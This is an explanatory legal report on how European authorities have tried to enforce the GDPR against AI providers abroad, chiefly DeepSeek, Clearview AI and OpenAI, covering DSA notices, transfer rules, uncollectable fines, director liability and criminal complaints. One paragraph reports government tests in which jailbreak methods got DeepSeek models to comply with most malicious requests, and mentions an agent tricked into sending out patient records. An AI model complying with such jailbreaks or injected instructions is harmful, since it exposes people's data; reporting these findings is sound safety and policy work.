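Several German authorities began examining DeepSeek together in February 2025. On 6 May the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp chose not to fine the company because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*.

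On 27 June, Kamp reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She coordinated the report with three other German authorities.

Article 16 requires any company that hosts other people's content, including an app store, to let anybody report content they consider illegal. An authority that uses it has no more power than a private person would. The DSA defines illegal content broadly, so that it includes information connected with an unlawful activity, such as the provision of an unlawful service. A report then goes through these steps:

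1. The sender explains why the content is illegal and where it is.
2. The platform confirms receipt, reviews the notice diligently and without undue delay, and tells the sender what it has decided and how to challenge the decision.
3. If the platform refuses to act, the sender can use its internal complaints system free of charge, under Article 20.
4. If that fails, the sender can go to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

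The platform has to make a decision, but it does not have to remove the content. Liability rules create pressure to remove it. A host is normally not liable for illegal content it stores for others as long as it does not know about the content, or acts quickly once it does. A notice can give it that knowledge, but only if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

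Berlin's notice probably would not have met that condition. An Apple employee can recognise a counterfeit handbag without much research, but would need to study Chinese surveillance law and the GDPR's transfer rules to decide whether Kamp was right. Christakis argued soon afterwards that Article 16 was the wrong tool. According to a summary by the Cross-Border Data Forum, he reasoned that a notice gives the platform knowledge only of an allegation.

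Google and Apple refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The commissioner planned to complain to both companies under Article 20 and, if that failed, perhaps to go to a dispute settlement body. No result was public by early December 2026, more than 17 months after the notices.

Apple and Google probably risked little by refusing. Even if they lost the DSA's protection, someone would still have to show that another law made them liable for what DeepSeek does with its users' conversations. That would be difficult under the GDPR, because they do not decide how DeepSeek uses the data or handle it on DeepSeek's behalf.

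For the same reason, Kamp could not order them to remove the app. Her power to give orders under Article 58 of the GDPR concerns controllers and processors. Authorities can also order platforms to act against illegal content under Article 9 of the DSA, but only if another law gives them the power to do so.

Kamp addressed the notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, both Irish companies. The Irish media regulator and the European Commission supervise their compliance with the DSA, but the German agency that Kamp informed beforehand does not.

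More broadly, Christakis and Raj worry that notices of this kind turn private companies into judges of difficult data protection disputes, and that an app could disappear in one EU country but stay in another. The first worry is more serious. The GDPR already allows national authorities to reach different results about a company with no EU office, but those authorities are public bodies whose decisions can be appealed in court. A notice would suit a breach that a store can check for itself, such as a missing privacy policy.

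Even a successful notice would only have stopped new downloads in Germany. The app would have stayed on phones that already had it, and the website would have remained open. The situation in Italy was similar on 30 January 2025, when the app was no longer in the stores but registered users could still log in.

### Whether DeepSeek "transfers" data to China

Kamp's notice relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. Companies may send data freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, and China is not one of them. For other countries, Article 46 requires safeguards, usually a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data, and enforceable rights for the people concerned. Kamp argued that DeepSeek had not shown such protection, given how much access the Chinese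 authorities have to data held by Chinese companies.

Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, accepts that the concern is legitimate but thinks Kamp chose the wrong rule. In the usual case, a European company collects data and then sends it to China. DeepSeek has no European company, so a question typed in Hamburg goes straight to the Chinese controller.

The GDPR does not define "transfer", so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions. A controller or processor subject to the GDPR for the processing in question must disclose the data or make it available, the recipient must be another controller or processor, and the recipient must be outside the EEA. In the Board's first example, a woman in Italy orders a dress from a Singapore shop's website. She is a customer giving her own details, not a controller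 or processor, so there is no transfer and Chapter V does not apply.

This reading has a practical basis. The standard contracts are between a company that sends data and one that receives it, and a customer buying a dress can hardly audit a shop in Singapore. If direct collection counted as a transfer, almost every foreign website with European customers would break the law.

However, the dress example does not answer the second part of the Berlin argument. Both the press release and the annual report refer to DeepSeek passing users' data to Chinese processors. According to a JD Supra article on the draft guidelines, a company abroad that is subject to the GDPR through Article 3(2) must itself follow Chapter V when it transfers data. If DeepSeek passes European users' prompts to a separate cloud company in China, all three conditions seem to be met, even though the data was already in China.

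The Korean investigation showed that DeepSeek passed Korean prompts to an outside processor, at least until April 2025. Kamp has not named the processors that received German users' data, and Christakis treats DeepSeek as the only company involved when users type their questions. So the better view is probably that collecting the data is not a transfer, but passing it to an outside processor is. On that view Kamp's claim could succeed, but DeepSeek could end the breach of Article 46 by running its own servers, even though the data would stay in China and be just as exposed to the Chinese authorities.

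Whether an authority relies on Article 46 or Article 32 affects what it has to prove and what it can demand. Under Article 46, the company must show that the safeguards work in the country concerned, and DeepSeek's promises cannot change the powers Chinese law gives officials. A strict authority could therefore rule out sending data to almost any Chinese processor. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, which leaves more room to argue about matters such as encryption or how long the company keeps conversations. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is also twice that for poor security.

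The Garante relied on Article 32 and, as Romano notes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, gave no opinion on the transfer rules. Article 32 was the safer ground because it applies however the data reached China. The EDPB's guidelines support this approach to some extent. The EDPB advises companies to consider a foreign country's laws even when there is no transfer, and accepts that a company may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully use the data there. However, the Garante gave little reasoning and did not explain which security measures would have been enough.

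An awkward consequence of the Board's definition is that Chapter V applies more clearly to Chinese companies that set up in Europe than to those that don't. In May 2025 the Irish DPC fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because its staff in China had access to European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected. TikTok has an Irish company that makes the data available to others, so Chapter V clearly applied. DeepSeek, with no European company, could collect similar data directly in China and at least argue that Chapter V did not apply.

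### Running the same model in Europe

Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a hospital in Turin can run one on its own servers without sending its staff's prompts to China. The Italian order does not prevent this, because it covers what the two Chinese companies do with data in running the DeepSeek service.

The GDPR then applies to whoever runs the model, such as the hospital or a Frankfurt cloud company that offers a public chatbot based on it. DeepSeek receives no data in either case and has no duties for that use.

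This makes enforcement much easier, because the authority can visit the hospital, read its contracts and fine it if necessary. The questions about storage in China also no longer arise.

Some of the other questions have no one who can answer them. If DeepSeek's model contains false information about a teacher in Graz, the teacher can complain to whichever company is running it, but that company did not choose the training data and may not be able to correct the model. The Berlin annual report points out that removing a piece of personal data from a language model may be impossible without deleting or retraining the whole model. For a published model, that would mean every copy, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies.

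The EDPB addressed part of this problem in a December 2024 opinion on AI models. It said that a company deploying another developer's model should appropriately assess whether the model was trained lawfully, for example by checking whether an authority or court has found a breach. A ruling against a developer abroad could therefore have some effect in Europe even if the developer ignored it, because European companies using the model would have to take it into account. The Garante's order against DeepSeek does not have this effect, because it concerns the chatbot service and does not decide whether DeepSeek trained its models lawfully.

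Running a model locally does not make it safe in other respects. Christakis cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tried 17 known methods of getting round a model's safety training. DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models tested. The researchers ran the DeepSeek models on their own machines, so the weakness is in the models themselves and would also be present in a copy run in Turin. Data protection law covers this weakness only where it threatens personal data, for instance if an attacker tricks an AI agent with access to patients' records into sending them out.

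### Action against customers

Two authorities acted against Clearview's customers before any EU authority had fined Clearview itself. In February 2021 the Swedish authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation and the police had not assessed the risks. It also ordered the police to train their staff, tell people, where secrecy rules allowed, that their pictures had been sent to Clearview, and get the pictures deleted as far as possible.

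In September 2021 Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board. A unit that investigates child sexual abuse had tried Clearview in early 2020 to identify possible victims, without the board's knowledge. The ombudsman told the police to inform the people they could identify and to ask Clearview to delete their data.

Neither authority had to show that the GDPR covered Clearview. National rules based on a separate EU directive govern police criminal investigations, and a Swedish police force can hardly argue that Swedish law does not apply to it. The police also had records, known staff and a reason to obey. But both authorities still depended on Clearview for the last step, deletion, and could not check that it happened.

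When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, it warned that using Clearview's services was also illegal and that Dutch organisations that did so could expect heavy fines. A warning like this takes little effort and can reach all potential customers at once, including those the authority doesn't know about.

Enforcement against customers can deprive a company of its European income, but that matters only if the company needs the income. Clearview could still sell to American police forces after losing European ones, and people in Sweden remained in its database. The Swedish fine protected people whose pictures Swedish officers might have uploaded, but it did not prevent a sheriff in Florida from searching the database.

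DeepSeek's business customers are a more promising target, because cutting them off deals with most of the harm that authorities complained about. If a German insurer sends customers' letters to DeepSeek's servers for translation, it is a controller in the EU disclosing data to a company in China. That is a transfer under any definition, so the argument over direct collection does not apply, and Kamp could order a Berlin insurer to stop. Her counterpart in Hesse advised organisations in February 2025 to choose only AI providers that can demonstrate compliance with the GDPR, and to check whether a provider outside the EU has appointed a representative.

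The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so an authority cannot fine a private user, such as a student, for asking DeepSeek about her own homework or health. In February 2025 the chairman of the Dutch authority, Aleid Wolfsen, warned users that if they uploaded other people's data, it might end up in China without those people's knowledge, but authorities are unlikely to fine individuals for doing so.

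Some governments have acted as customers. Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic barred officials from using DeepSeek at work, mainly for security reasons, and the Danish parliament banned it from the devices it issues. They could do this without any power over DeepSeek because they control their own equipment.

### What the usage figures can tell

Christakis and Raj report that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out. They also cite Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share in early 2026: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 11–18% in parts of Africa, and a low share in Europe and North America. They conclude that regulation did not slow DeepSeek worldwide but did so at least partly in the West.

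The 960% figure has little to do with European enforcement because it measures growth in worldwide downloads of model files, mostly by developers. The Garante and the Berlin authority acted against the chatbot, and neither had tried to stop people from downloading R1 to run it locally. DeepSeek was also little known before January 2025, and growth from a small base produces large percentages.

The low share in Europe is more relevant, but authorities did not necessarily cause it. DeepSeek was also unpopular in the United States, which has no equivalent of the GDPR, although many public bodies there banned it from official devices. Europeans could choose among several well-known American chatbots, while American services were restricted in Belarus and Cuba. In some countries, DeepSeek came already installed on Huawei phones. These differences might explain the whole pattern even if data protection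 law had no effect. Microsoft, which produced the estimates, also sells competing AI products.

A useful test would compare DeepSeek's use in Italy with its use in Germany or Spain, before and after 30 January 2025. Because the app disappeared from Italian stores but not German ones, any effect should appear as a gap in use between the two countries, after allowing for Italians who connected through a virtual private network. Christakis and Raj do not give these figures.

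## Fines and the problem of collecting them

European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI nearly €96 million over its face search engine, and there is no sign that the company has paid any of it. OpenAI and Luka negotiated with the Garante because they wanted to reopen their services in Italy. Clearview has no office, customers or known property in the EU, so its case shows what a fine achieves without that kind of incentive.

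### The decisions against Clearview

Six authorities ruled against Clearview between 2021 and 2024, and four of them fined it.

| Authority | Date of decision | Fine | Main findings | Orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamburg | January 2021 | None | Clearview should have erased a complainant's face data | Delete that data |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis, too little information, new purpose for old pictures, no limit on storage, no EU representative | Stop collecting data on people in Italy, delete what it holds |
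| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis, too little information, breach of the right of access, no EU representative | Stop collecting data on people in Greece, delete what it holds |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis, breach of the rights of access and erasure, no cooperation | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, delete what it holds |
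| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | Clearview had not obeyed the October order | None |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Clearview used the complainant's face data illegally | Delete that data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No legal basis, illegal use of biometric data, too little information, two access requests ignored, no EU representative | Four orders to end the breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

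The two decisions without a fine each protected one person. In Hamburg, Matthias Marx had asked Clearview what data it held on him, and the authority ordered the company to delete the numbers representing his face. The decision also confirmed that the GDPR covers Clearview, as Vlačihová notes in *60 miliard tváří* on the Czech site Lupa.cz. The Austrian order was similarly narrow, and Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at the campaign group noyb, objected that Clearview's conduct seemed to be illegal only if you complained about it, according to *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

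In late 2021 the French authority, the CNIL, told Clearview to stop within two months. When the company did nothing, the CNIL fined it and gave it another two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview denied that France had any jurisdiction over it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* records that the company sent no proof of compliance by the deadline. The CNIL then demanded €5.2 million, or 52 days at the daily rate.

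The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its decision against Clearview AI in September 2024, almost four months after adopting it. *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (Library of Congress, 2024) reports that the authority found Clearview had knowingly continued its conduct after other European authorities had penalised it, and treated this as a sign of intent. Intent can raise a fine, so the earlier fines had a legal effect even though nobody had collected them.

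The Dutch fine on Clearview is one and a half times the €20 million cap that applies to one set of linked operations at a company of its size. The authority must have counted some of the breaches, perhaps the ignored access requests, as separate conduct. Clearview could have asked a Dutch court to review that reasoning but never did.

### What Clearview owes and what it has paid

The four fines total €90.5 million, or €95.7 million with the French penalty. If the Dutch penalties also reach their maximum, Clearview will owe €100.8 million. noyb's figure of roughly €100 million fits only if it includes the penalties. The sums can be added together although they concern the same database, because each authority can fine a company only for the data of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* points out.

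No authority has reported receiving any of this money. The French and Greek authorities had failed to get Clearview to pay by September 2024, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). The Italian fine was still unpaid in April 2025. Evidence about the Dutch fine is weaker. Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, a company blog post from 2024 that was later updated, says that Clearview had not paid by mid-2025 and that the additional penalty was accruing.

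Companies with large European offices also pay slowly. The Irish DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it is payable, and companies such as Meta and TikTok can dispute it for years. They have billions of euros in Irish assets, though, so the state can expect to be paid if it wins. Clearview, by contrast, still hasn't paid even though its legal dispute in the EU is over.

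The legal dispute over the EU decisions is over because Clearview did not challenge them. In the Netherlands, a company normally has six weeks to file an objection with the authority, and it can go to court only after doing so. Clearview did not object and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told Reuters that the Dutch decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" (Insurance Journal, 2024). His complaint about due process is weak because Clearview did not use the procedure open to it, but he may well be right that the fine is unenforceable.

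Clearview did appeal in Britain and won the first round, which shows that it could have made a case in The Hague too. It probably saw little point in appealing there because it had nothing to protect. Taking part in a foreign case can also make it harder to argue later in an American court that the foreign court had no jurisdiction. As a result, no EU court has ruled on whether Clearview monitors people in the EU or been able to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

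### Why the money does not arrive

Before an authority can collect a fine, it has to validly serve the decision on the company. This proved difficult with Clearview, which had ignored its duty to appoint an EU representative who could receive papers. Vlačihová reports that the Greek authority failed to serve its decision. In April 2025, more than three years after the Italian fine, Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's four members, said the authority was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to officially notify Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The main treaty on serving papers abroad, the Hague Service Convention, covers civil and commercial matters, and European governments often consider a regulator's fine to be neither.

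If the company still does not pay and has no property in the EU, the state's collectors can try to seize money that others owe it, such as an unpaid bill. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so nobody there is likely to owe it anything.

A chatbot provider is a better target for this method. When people in Italy subscribe to a Californian companion app through their phones, the app store collects the money, keeps its commission and passes the rest to the provider. If an Irish company makes those payments, it owes the provider money that an Irish bailiff might be able to seize. Italy would need Ireland's help, but the EU rules under which member states collect each other's financial penalties mainly concern criminal cases. No authority has announced an attempt to do this to an AI provider, though it seems more promising than asking an American court to collect the fine.

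American courts have long refused to enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished between a law that punishes an offence against the state and one that compensates an injured person. A data protection fine punishes the company and goes to the treasury, so it is a penalty in this sense. New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, has a statute that makes it fairly easy to enforce foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. It also covers only court decisions, and the Garante is a regulator.

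Scorza suggested that an American judge could order Clearview to cooperate once it has been notified. That seems optimistic, because valid notification would remove only one obstacle. No treaty requires the United States to collect European administrative fines, and Scorza was frustrated by the lack of an international convention.

Article 50 of the GDPR calls for cooperation with other countries, including help with notifications and investigations, but it gives an authority no right to have a fine collected abroad. The Commission announced in 2020 that it would seek permission to negotiate enforcement agreements. As of early December 2026, there was no agreement under which the United States would collect GDPR fines.

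A 2006 US law lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies and use its investigative powers on their behalf without a treaty, if the conduct resembles something that US consumer law forbids. This might help the Garante find out what data Clearview still holds, but it does not allow the FTC to collect Italy's €20 million fine. The US government is also an awkward partner in this case because Clearview has been seeking more federal contracts for its face search.

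### Daily and monthly penalties

To discourage delay, an authority can add a penalty for each day or month that the company disobeys an order. This often works against a company with a European bank account, because the debt grows until somebody collects it, but it has no effect on a company that expects never to pay.

At the French rate of €100,000 a day, a year of non-compliance would have cost Clearview €36.5 million, but the CNIL has not announced any demand after the first, for €5.2 million. The Dutch penalties are capped at €5.1 million, about a sixth of a fine that Clearview was already refusing to pay. The authorities can hardly have expected much from these additional sums, although each demand puts on record that the breach continued.

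In 2006 a federal appeals court in California considered this kind of penalty. A French court had threatened to fine Yahoo daily because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, and the judges thought it very unlikely that any American court would enforce the penalties. Ten years later the same appeals court allowed enforcement of a French penalty of €2 million in a dispute over photographs of Picasso's works (*De Fontbrune v. Wofsy*). That penalty was owed to the private owner of the copyright, and the judges saw it as closer to damages. The CNIL's penalty is owed to the French state, so the Yahoo case is the closer comparison.

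### Making directors pay

When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview, it said it would investigate whether it could also fine the company's managers. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that directors are already liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and do not, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The GDPR itself provides for fines on controllers and processors. Wolfsen's argument rests on Dutch law, which lets regulators penalise the people who directed a company's breach as well as the company.

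It should not be hard to prove that the people in charge of Clearview knew about the violations. By May 2024 the company had received decisions from several European authorities and had publicly rejected the French one. The Dutch finding that the company deliberately continued the violations would also support a case against those people.

It is less clear who would be held responsible. Computable mentions Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder, and his fellow directors. Ton-That stepped down as chief executive in December 2024, and his successors could say that they inherited the database and the dispute. That would be a poor excuse for anything that happened later, since they could have read the decisions when they took over.

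Nadia Benaissa of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom welcomed the idea of personal fines. People may care more about their own savings and careers than about their employer's debts, which is an advantage of fining them personally. But a personal fine is still an administrative fine, so if the director lives and keeps his money in New York, the authority has to serve and collect it under the same rules as a fine on the company, and an American court would have the same reasons to refuse. The Dutch authority also cannot have someone arrested at Schiphol airport for not paying. By early December 2026, more than two years after Wolfsen's statement, the authority had not announced a fine on any Clearview manager.

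### The criminal complaint in Austria

Police and prosecutors have powers that data protection authorities lack. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Article 84 of the GDPR requires EU countries to set other penalties, which can be criminal, for breaches, especially those that do not attract fines. Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act contains a criminal offence of this kind.

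Section 63 covers someone who illegally obtains personal data, or has access to it through their job, and then uses it or passes it on. The person must intend to enrich themselves or someone else unlawfully, or to harm the data subjects. The data subjects must also have a legitimate interest in keeping the data secret. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

Clearview sells searches of pictures that it took without permission, so prosecutors would have a fairly direct argument that it meant to profit. Secrecy would be much harder to establish, because the pictures came from public web pages and Austrian law does not normally recognise an interest in the secrecy of information that is generally available. noyb would presumably answer that the face vectors were never public, since somebody who posts a holiday photograph has not published a code that lets a police force in another country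 link it to every other picture of them. That seems the stronger view, and several authorities have ruled that the vectors are biometric data with special protection. But a criminal court interprets offences narrowly and is not bound to agree with a regulator.

The earlier fines might also help Clearview. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may be tried or punished twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence anywhere in the EU, and the Court of Justice has applied this to large administrative fines. The Dutch fine is final, so the company could argue that Austria may not prosecute it over the same database. That argument would not protect Clearview's managers, because no authority has fined them. Prosecutors could also reply that the Dutch case concerned people in the Netherlands.

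The advantage of a criminal case is that a suspect can be arrested when travelling. Austria can issue a European arrest warrant for an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 12 months, a threshold that section 63 just meets. A Clearview executive who landed in Paris could then face arrest and surrender to Austria. An executive who stayed in the United States would be fairly safe, because countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a serious crime in both places. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, compared the case with bicycle theft, which European states already prosecute across borders.

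noyb's filing against Clearview AI is a criminal complaint. Only prosecutors can bring charges, so the headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* is inaccurate. Austrian prosecutors have to examine any sufficiently concrete suspicion but can close the case if they find too little evidence. Neither noyb nor the prosecutors had announced any charges by early December 2026, 13 months after the complaint.

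### What Americans obtained in court

Clearview has made concessions in courts that can seize its assets. The most important law in these cases was Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a person's face data. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Clearview's database held millions of faces, so a jury might have awarded more than the company could pay.

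The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies access to its database anywhere in the United States and, for five years, not to sell to the state of Illinois or its local police. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that all Clearview's clients now work on criminal or national security investigations. Its earlier clients included Walmart and Bank of America, according to noyb.

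Other people sued Clearview for money, and a federal judge in Chicago combined their cases into a class action covering people across the United States. Clearview did not have the cash for a large settlement, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold, listed on a stock exchange or liquidated. A court-appointed official could choose to claim 17% of its revenue over a set period instead. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the deal on 20 March 2025. The stake was worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

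This is much more than European authorities have obtained, but the class did not get cash immediately, and the settlement did not stop the company from scraping. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to it, partly because it gives the victims a financial interest in Clearview selling more searches of the database that contains their faces.

The settlement also suggests that the European fines would have been hard to collect in full even if Clearview had been based in Paris. They come to well over a third of its 2024 valuation, and the company told the American court that it could not pay a much smaller sum. A French or Dutch court would probably have faced the same choice between bankruptcy and a deal, but either outcome would have given the court control over what happened to the database.

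Europeans could sue for damages, as Americans have. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, and an American court is more likely to enforce a judgment that compensates victims than a fine. The American court would still ask whether the European court had a fair basis for jurisdiction over a company with no presence in the EU. The claimants would also have to prove that they suffered harm, because the GDPR, unlike the Illinois law, does not set a fixed sum per person.

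### The fines on AI providers so far

The table lists the publicly known GDPR fines on AI providers that had no EU establishment when the case began. It does not include Clearview's British fine, which is still under appeal.

| Provider | Authority and date | Sum | Appeal | Latest known status | Amount known to be collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearview AI | Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | None | Unpaid in April 2025 | None |
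| Clearview AI | Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | None | Unpaid in September 2024 | None |
| Clearview AI | France, October 2022 | €20 million | None | Unpaid in September 2024 | None |
| Clearview AI | France, April 2023 (penalty) | €5.2 million | None | No report of payment | None |
| Clearview AI | Netherlands, May 2024 | €30.5 million | None, right to appeal lost | Reportedly unpaid in mid-2025 | None |
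| OpenAI | Italy, December 2024 | €15 million | Yes | Annulled in March 2026 | None |
| Luka (Replika) | Italy, April 2025 | €5 million | Yes | No public ruling | None |
| Character Technologies | Italy, July 2026 | €158,000 | None known | No news of payment | None |

The fines total almost €116 million. Without the annulled OpenAI fine, the total is just under €101 million, of which Clearview owes about 95%. The lack of collected money is therefore strong evidence about Clearview but much weaker evidence about AI companies in general. Luka's fine was still in dispute when last reported, and Character Technologies may have paid its small fine without announcing it.

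OpenAI and Luka, which risked losing Italian users, both challenged their fines in court, while Clearview ignored the EU fines. A company contests a fine if it thinks it may otherwise have to pay, or that the finding could damage its business, so the fines on the two chatbot providers probably had some force even before anyone tried to collect them.

### What an unpaid fine can still do

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts Clearview among its successful interventions in its 2024 annual report. That may be fair if the aim was to warn Dutch organisations, but it is hard to see success in protecting the people in Clearview's database. The database roughly tripled in size in the years after the CNIL imposed its fine. Much of the growth may have had nothing to do with Europe, but Clearview has never shown that it removed Europeans.

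An unpaid fine could drive away a company's customers. Clearview has no known customers in the EU today, and it says on its website that it does not offer its technology there, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The timing suggests that the fines did not cause this. In May 2021, before any authority had fined it, Clearview already said that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to the IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. Police in Sweden and Finland had used the service by then. Sweden's fine on its police is a more likely deterrent, since a police chief has more reason to worry about a fine on his own force than about one on a supplier in New York.

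Interest in the technology also persists in Europe. In 2024 Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police search databases similar to Clearview's, after journalists using a comparable tool helped find a fugitive wanted for decades. This suggests that legal restrictions keep European police away from Clearview and that new laws could change this, though it does not mean that German police would have bought from the company.

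There is little evidence that the fines deterred investors. Clearview was valued at about $130 million when it raised money in 2021 and at $225 million in January 2024, after three authorities had fined it. The value might have risen further without the fines, but American government contracts probably mattered far more. A buyer with European subsidiaries, however, might not want to bring a company with €96 million of unpaid fines into its group. That would also hurt the Americans in the class action, whose stake pays out if somebody buys the company.

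Effects on travel are even harder to document. A fine on a company does not restrict where its executives can travel, and no manager is publicly known to have cancelled a trip to Europe because of one. An arrest warrant would have much more effect, but whether one is issued depends on the Austrian prosecutors.

The most plausible lasting effect of the fines is to keep Clearview out of the EU market. If it opened an office in Madrid or sold its service to a police force in Athens, it would have property or money owed to it that the authorities could try to seize. Clearview can do without the EU market because it has customers elsewhere. Leaving a fine unpaid would be much more expensive for a company that hoped to sell subscriptions across Europe.

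This effect may also fade, since fines expire. Italy's general limit for collecting an administrative fine is five years, although a formal demand can restart that period. The Garante therefore has a practical reason to have its decision served on Clearview, even if no American judge ever enforces it.

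## When a provider opens an EU office during a case

An authority can lose a case against a company abroad if the company opens an office in another EU country before the authority decides. The company can then use the one-stop-shop, which makes the authority in that country the lead authority. This happened to the Garante, which fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. The Irish DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority more than eight months earlier, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine for that reason in March 2026.

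### From the ban to the annulment

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, with no EU establishment |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop using data about people in Italy |
| 19 May and 20 November 2023 | OpenAI answers two rounds of questions |
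| 26 January 2024 | The Garante sends OpenAI formal charges |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland as an EU establishment |
| 11 April 2024 | The Garante holds its final hearing |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision (judgment 4153/2026) |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's full reasoning becomes public |

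OpenAI set up its Irish company six days before the ban, but this did not immediately change which authority could act. PPC Land points out that incorporation creates a company under national law and does not by itself amount to an establishment under the GDPR. The GDPR has no formal procedure for recognising an establishment, but both sides treated the Irish DPC's letter of 15 February 2024 as the point when Ireland took over. The Garante had sent its charges 20 days earlier.

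The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training its models, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run the information campaign the Garante ordered in April 2023. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, using this power for the first time, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

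OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The court suspended the €15 million fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount from a major bank or insurer, payable on first demand. OpenAI did so in May 2025. If the Garante had won, the state could have collected the money without looking for assets in San Francisco, whereas none of the fines on Clearview were secured this way.

### The 2019 opinion

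The GDPR has no rule for a company that opens, moves or closes its main EU office during a case. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's responsibility for a case becomes fixed, and suggested several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision in its *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), so a case can pass to another authority at any time before then.

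The Board also applied this to companies from outside the EEA. If such a company creates a main or single establishment there, "every pending proceeding" goes to that country's authority, which must then cooperate with the others. The first authority's earlier actions remain valid, and the evidence it gathered can be used by the new lead authority.

The Board's reasons were mostly practical. The date of a final decision is easy to establish, so there is less risk that two authorities will both claim a case or that neither will. The new lead authority also has a company office on its territory and can enforce its decisions. Because companies might shop around for a convenient regulator, the Board required them to prove that a new establishment is real and lasting, and told authorities to check.

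### Why the Garante lost

The Garante accepted that Ireland had taken over any continuing breach, so it kept the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and referred the one it considered ongoing to the Irish authority. That breach probably concerned the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, because Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists false information among the reasons for the 2023 ban, but the court's list of breaches omits accuracy. Chiara, however, does include accuracy among the breaches.

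The Garante justified keeping the rest by relying on a sentence in the 2019 opinion. The Board wrote that the questions put to it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", meaning a single breach that lasts or a series of similar ones. The Garante concluded that finished breaches stay with the authority that began the case.

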